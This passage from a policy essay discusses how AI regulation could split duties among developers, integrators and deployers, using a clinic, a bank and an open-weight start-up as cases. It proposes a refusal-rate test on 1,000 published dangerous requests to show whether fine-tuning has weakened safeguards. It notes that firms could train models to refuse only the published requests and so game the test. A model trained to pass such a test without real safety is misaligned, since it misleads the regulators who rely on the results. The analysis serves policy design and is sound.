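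The law must also define what the developer is responsible for. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary between a model and the system around it can leave some duties unassigned and assign others to two firms. It defines the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, which makes filters and web search part of the system. A law that regulated only "models" could therefore miss the safeguards that a developer adds to its own chatbot but leaves out of the version it sells to integrators.

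### A 12-person clinic with a bought-in assistant

Suppose a clinic with 12 staff, four of them doctors, buys one of the note-writing programs now common in hospitals. Each doctor sees 25 patients a day, so the program writes 100 notes. One note in 2,000 contains a dangerous error, such as the wrong dose of a drug.

The clinic will see about one dangerous error every 20 working days. If an update doubles the error rate, it will see about two in the same period, and nobody is likely to notice the increase. Suppose the integrator has 1,000 similar clinics as customers, and doctors report one error in ten. The integrator receives about 25 reports a week before the update and about 50 afterwards. The integrator can detect a change that no single clinic could, but only if the clinics send reports.

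Under the rule, the integrator would test the program before each update, collect reports from all its customers and withdraw a bad version. The developer would correct faults in the underlying model and warn integrators before changing it. The clinic's doctors would read each note before signing it because they, unlike the integrator, heard the patient.

Developers can have testing duties despite the common objection that they cannot foresee every use. Hadfield and Clark (2023) rightly argue in *Regulatory Markets* that the engineers behind a large language model cannot test it for everything people might do with it, and that users may be too far from the design to see how it could go wrong. The developer in this example doesn't need to foresee how the clinic prescribes, but it does need to test for hazards common to many uses, such as invented facts, and say which uses it has not tested.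 The integrator knows its product is for medical notes and can test for wrong doses.

Another objection is that the clinic might grow careless. Teichmann warns that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it. A doctor who hears that the integrator has tested the program may well stop reading the notes closely. This risk is a good reason to leave the doctor responsible for the signed note, but it doesn't justify requiring the clinic to run statistical tests it can't perform. The integrator can also make careful reading easier, for example by highlighting every dose and linking it to the moment in the recording when the doctor mentioned it.

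The clinic may have little legal right to this help, because not every medical program is high-risk under the AI Act. The software company Tiplu told Hacker and colleagues that its program for writing medical letters was not a medical device. It also said buyers had begun asking for promises that a product met every current and future legal requirement that might apply. A clinic with that promise in its contract would still not know how often the program gets a dose wrong. The duty to support deployers should therefore depend on what could go wrong in a product's normal use, even if it is not on the high-risk list.

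### A large bank building its own tools

Suppose a bank builds a program on a frontier model to help decide who gets a loan. The bank is both integrator and deployer, and it has data scientists, lawyers and thousands of past loan applications.

A bank can carry out most of the duties that a small firm cannot. If it approves 60% of 10,000 male applicants and 58% of 10,000 female applicants, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The bank can then investigate whether the difference is due to income or to a less defensible factor. It may also already have much of the organisation it needs. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that German banking rules already required many of the elements in the AI Act, and that it would prefer additions to those rules over a separate set of documents.

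The bank still has to rely on the developer's documentation for details of the model's training, as *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out. But it can bargain for test results and advance notice of updates, so it needs less legal protection than the clinic.

The bank might be worse off if developers had these duties than if they had none. If a developer were responsible for whatever its customers did, it might insist on reading the bank's prompts, storing them for months or approving each new use. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on developers could encourage widespread surveillance and entrench the developers' power. The danger is greater if the developer also sells its own lending software, because it could delay a competitor's product in the name of safety.

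Narrower duties would reduce this problem. The developer could be responsible for the model's general faults and for misuse such as malware, while the bank took full responsibility for its lending decisions and kept its customers' data to itself. If a developer restricts a use on safety grounds, it should have to publish the criteria, apply them to its own products and let the customer appeal to the regulator. The developer would still have bargaining power, but it would find it harder to use safety as an excuse for abusing that power.

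### A five-person start-up modifying an open-weight model

The hardest case is a five-person start-up that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and change. The start-up fine-tunes the model to answer questions about medicines and releases an app that reaches a million people.

The model's developer can't monitor the app or withdraw the start-up's copy. Teichmann describes how the AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source developers because they have given up control, which shifts the burden to whoever uses the model. But the developer had full control until it released the model. It could test how the model behaved without its safeguards, and decide not to release it if the results were too dangerous. After release, it can still publish its safety tests, warn users of faults it discovers and offer a corrected version. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly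 requires organisations that look after open-source software to report problems only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

Much of the work must stay with the start-up, because nobody else can test the modified version before its release. Aviation regulators make the same choice, though they require less for minor changes. In their comparison with other industries, Williams and colleagues explain that a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft has to test how they affect the whole aircraft, even though another company designed the aircraft.

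The start-up could easily be exempt under the test that Williams and colleagues propose for regulating such firms. If the original model is unregulated, the start-up has no duties under the test, however many people use its app. Even if the model is regulated, the start-up may have weakened the safeguards without knowing it, and might have no other reason to suspect a serious risk because it never checked for one. Capable firms that test their models would therefore be more likely to acquire duties than careless firms that don't.

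A short compulsory test would close much of this gap. Suppose the developer publishes 1,000 dangerous requests, of which the original model refuses 980. The start-up runs the same requests through its own version, which refuses only 850. It can then tell, without a safety expert, that its fine-tuning has damaged the safeguards. Because the weights are open, it can keep a copy of the original for comparison without anyone's permission. The law could require this test from any firm that offers a modified model to, say, more than 10,000 people, however small its staff. Firms could train a model to refuse the published requests, so the regulator would need some unpublished ones too.

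The requests would not show whether the app gives correct advice about medicines. The start-up would need a pharmacist to write questions and judge the answers. If it can't afford one, it should limit the app to something it can check, such as finding the right page of an official leaflet. This would be a real restriction on a small business, but a food business also has to change its product if nobody can make the existing one safe.

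Hadfield and Clark, then affiliated with OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, propose another way to supply the missing expertise. A government would set the required results and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. A private regulator with 200 small app companies as clients could develop a medicines test once and use it for all of them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that government would have to supervise the private regulators, which could otherwise compete by being lenient. That supervision would also take expertise, although the government would have fewer firms to watch.

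### Higher prices and fewer developers

Developers will pass on some of the cost of their duties. Giving them these duties can still be cheaper overall if one set of tests replaces thousands. If the tests cost $20 million a year, a developer with 200,000 business customers could recover the cost by charging each of them $100 a year.

For a small developer with 500 customers, the same tests would cost $40,000 per customer. Such a developer would probably go out of business or never start, leaving the large developers with less competition. This loss of competition is the strongest objection to upstream duties, because deployers would have even less power to demand information in a market with two or three developers.

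Williams and colleagues expect rules on firms that modify models to increase market concentration, because the burden often falls hardest on small firms. Leaving the duties downstream might therefore protect small developers at the expense of small integrators.

Governments can match developers' duties to the hazard their models pose. The most expensive tests should apply to models that are highly capable or widely used, while a small developer of a weaker model might only have to document it and report faults. Revenue thresholds such as the one in New York's RAISE Act are easy to apply, but revenue shouldn't be the only criterion because a small company could train a very dangerous model. Public funding for shared tests would also help small developers, although somebody would have to keep the tests current.

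### Duties for even the smallest deployer

Some duties should stay with every deployer because no supplier can perform them. For the clinic, they would be:

| The clinic's duty | What its supplier should provide |
|---|---|
| Know which AI products it uses, and check before using one for something new | A list of tested and unsuitable uses |
| Keep local information correct, such as its own referral contacts | A simple way to update it |
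| Have a doctor check each note before signing it | Notes that are easy to compare with the recording |
| Tell patients that it uses the program | A notice in plain language |
| Report dangerous errors | A report button, a reply, and a duty to inform the developer if the model is at fault |
| Stop using the program if it seems unsafe | A way to switch it off without losing old notes, and no charge for the time it is off |

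None of these requires a data scientist, but the clinic needs time and a way to work without the program. If the clinic has shortened appointments from 20 minutes to 15 because doctors no longer type, it may not be able to switch the program off on a busy Monday, so it should decide in advance which appointments it would cancel.

Hacker and colleagues would keep the duty to report problems but remove the AI Act's separate duties to monitor a high-risk system and suspend it. They argue that ordinary liability law already requires deployers to take such precautions, and that suppliers are sometimes in a better position to monitor. They are right that a small deployer shouldn't have to look for statistical patterns. But liability law works mainly after somebody is hurt. Their main example is a 2013 German judgment against Google over defamatory search suggestions, and Google both made and ran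 that system and had plenty of lawyers to interpret the judgment. A clinic manager is more likely to stop using a program that gets doses wrong if a written instruction says to do so.

The duty to report will not work if deployers fear a fine for every error. A clinic in that position will report very few, and the integrator will lack the information it needs to spot a bad update. Regulators should therefore not penalise a deployer for an honest mistake that it reports promptly, and should reserve fines for deployers that hide a serious incident or keep using a system they know to be dangerous.
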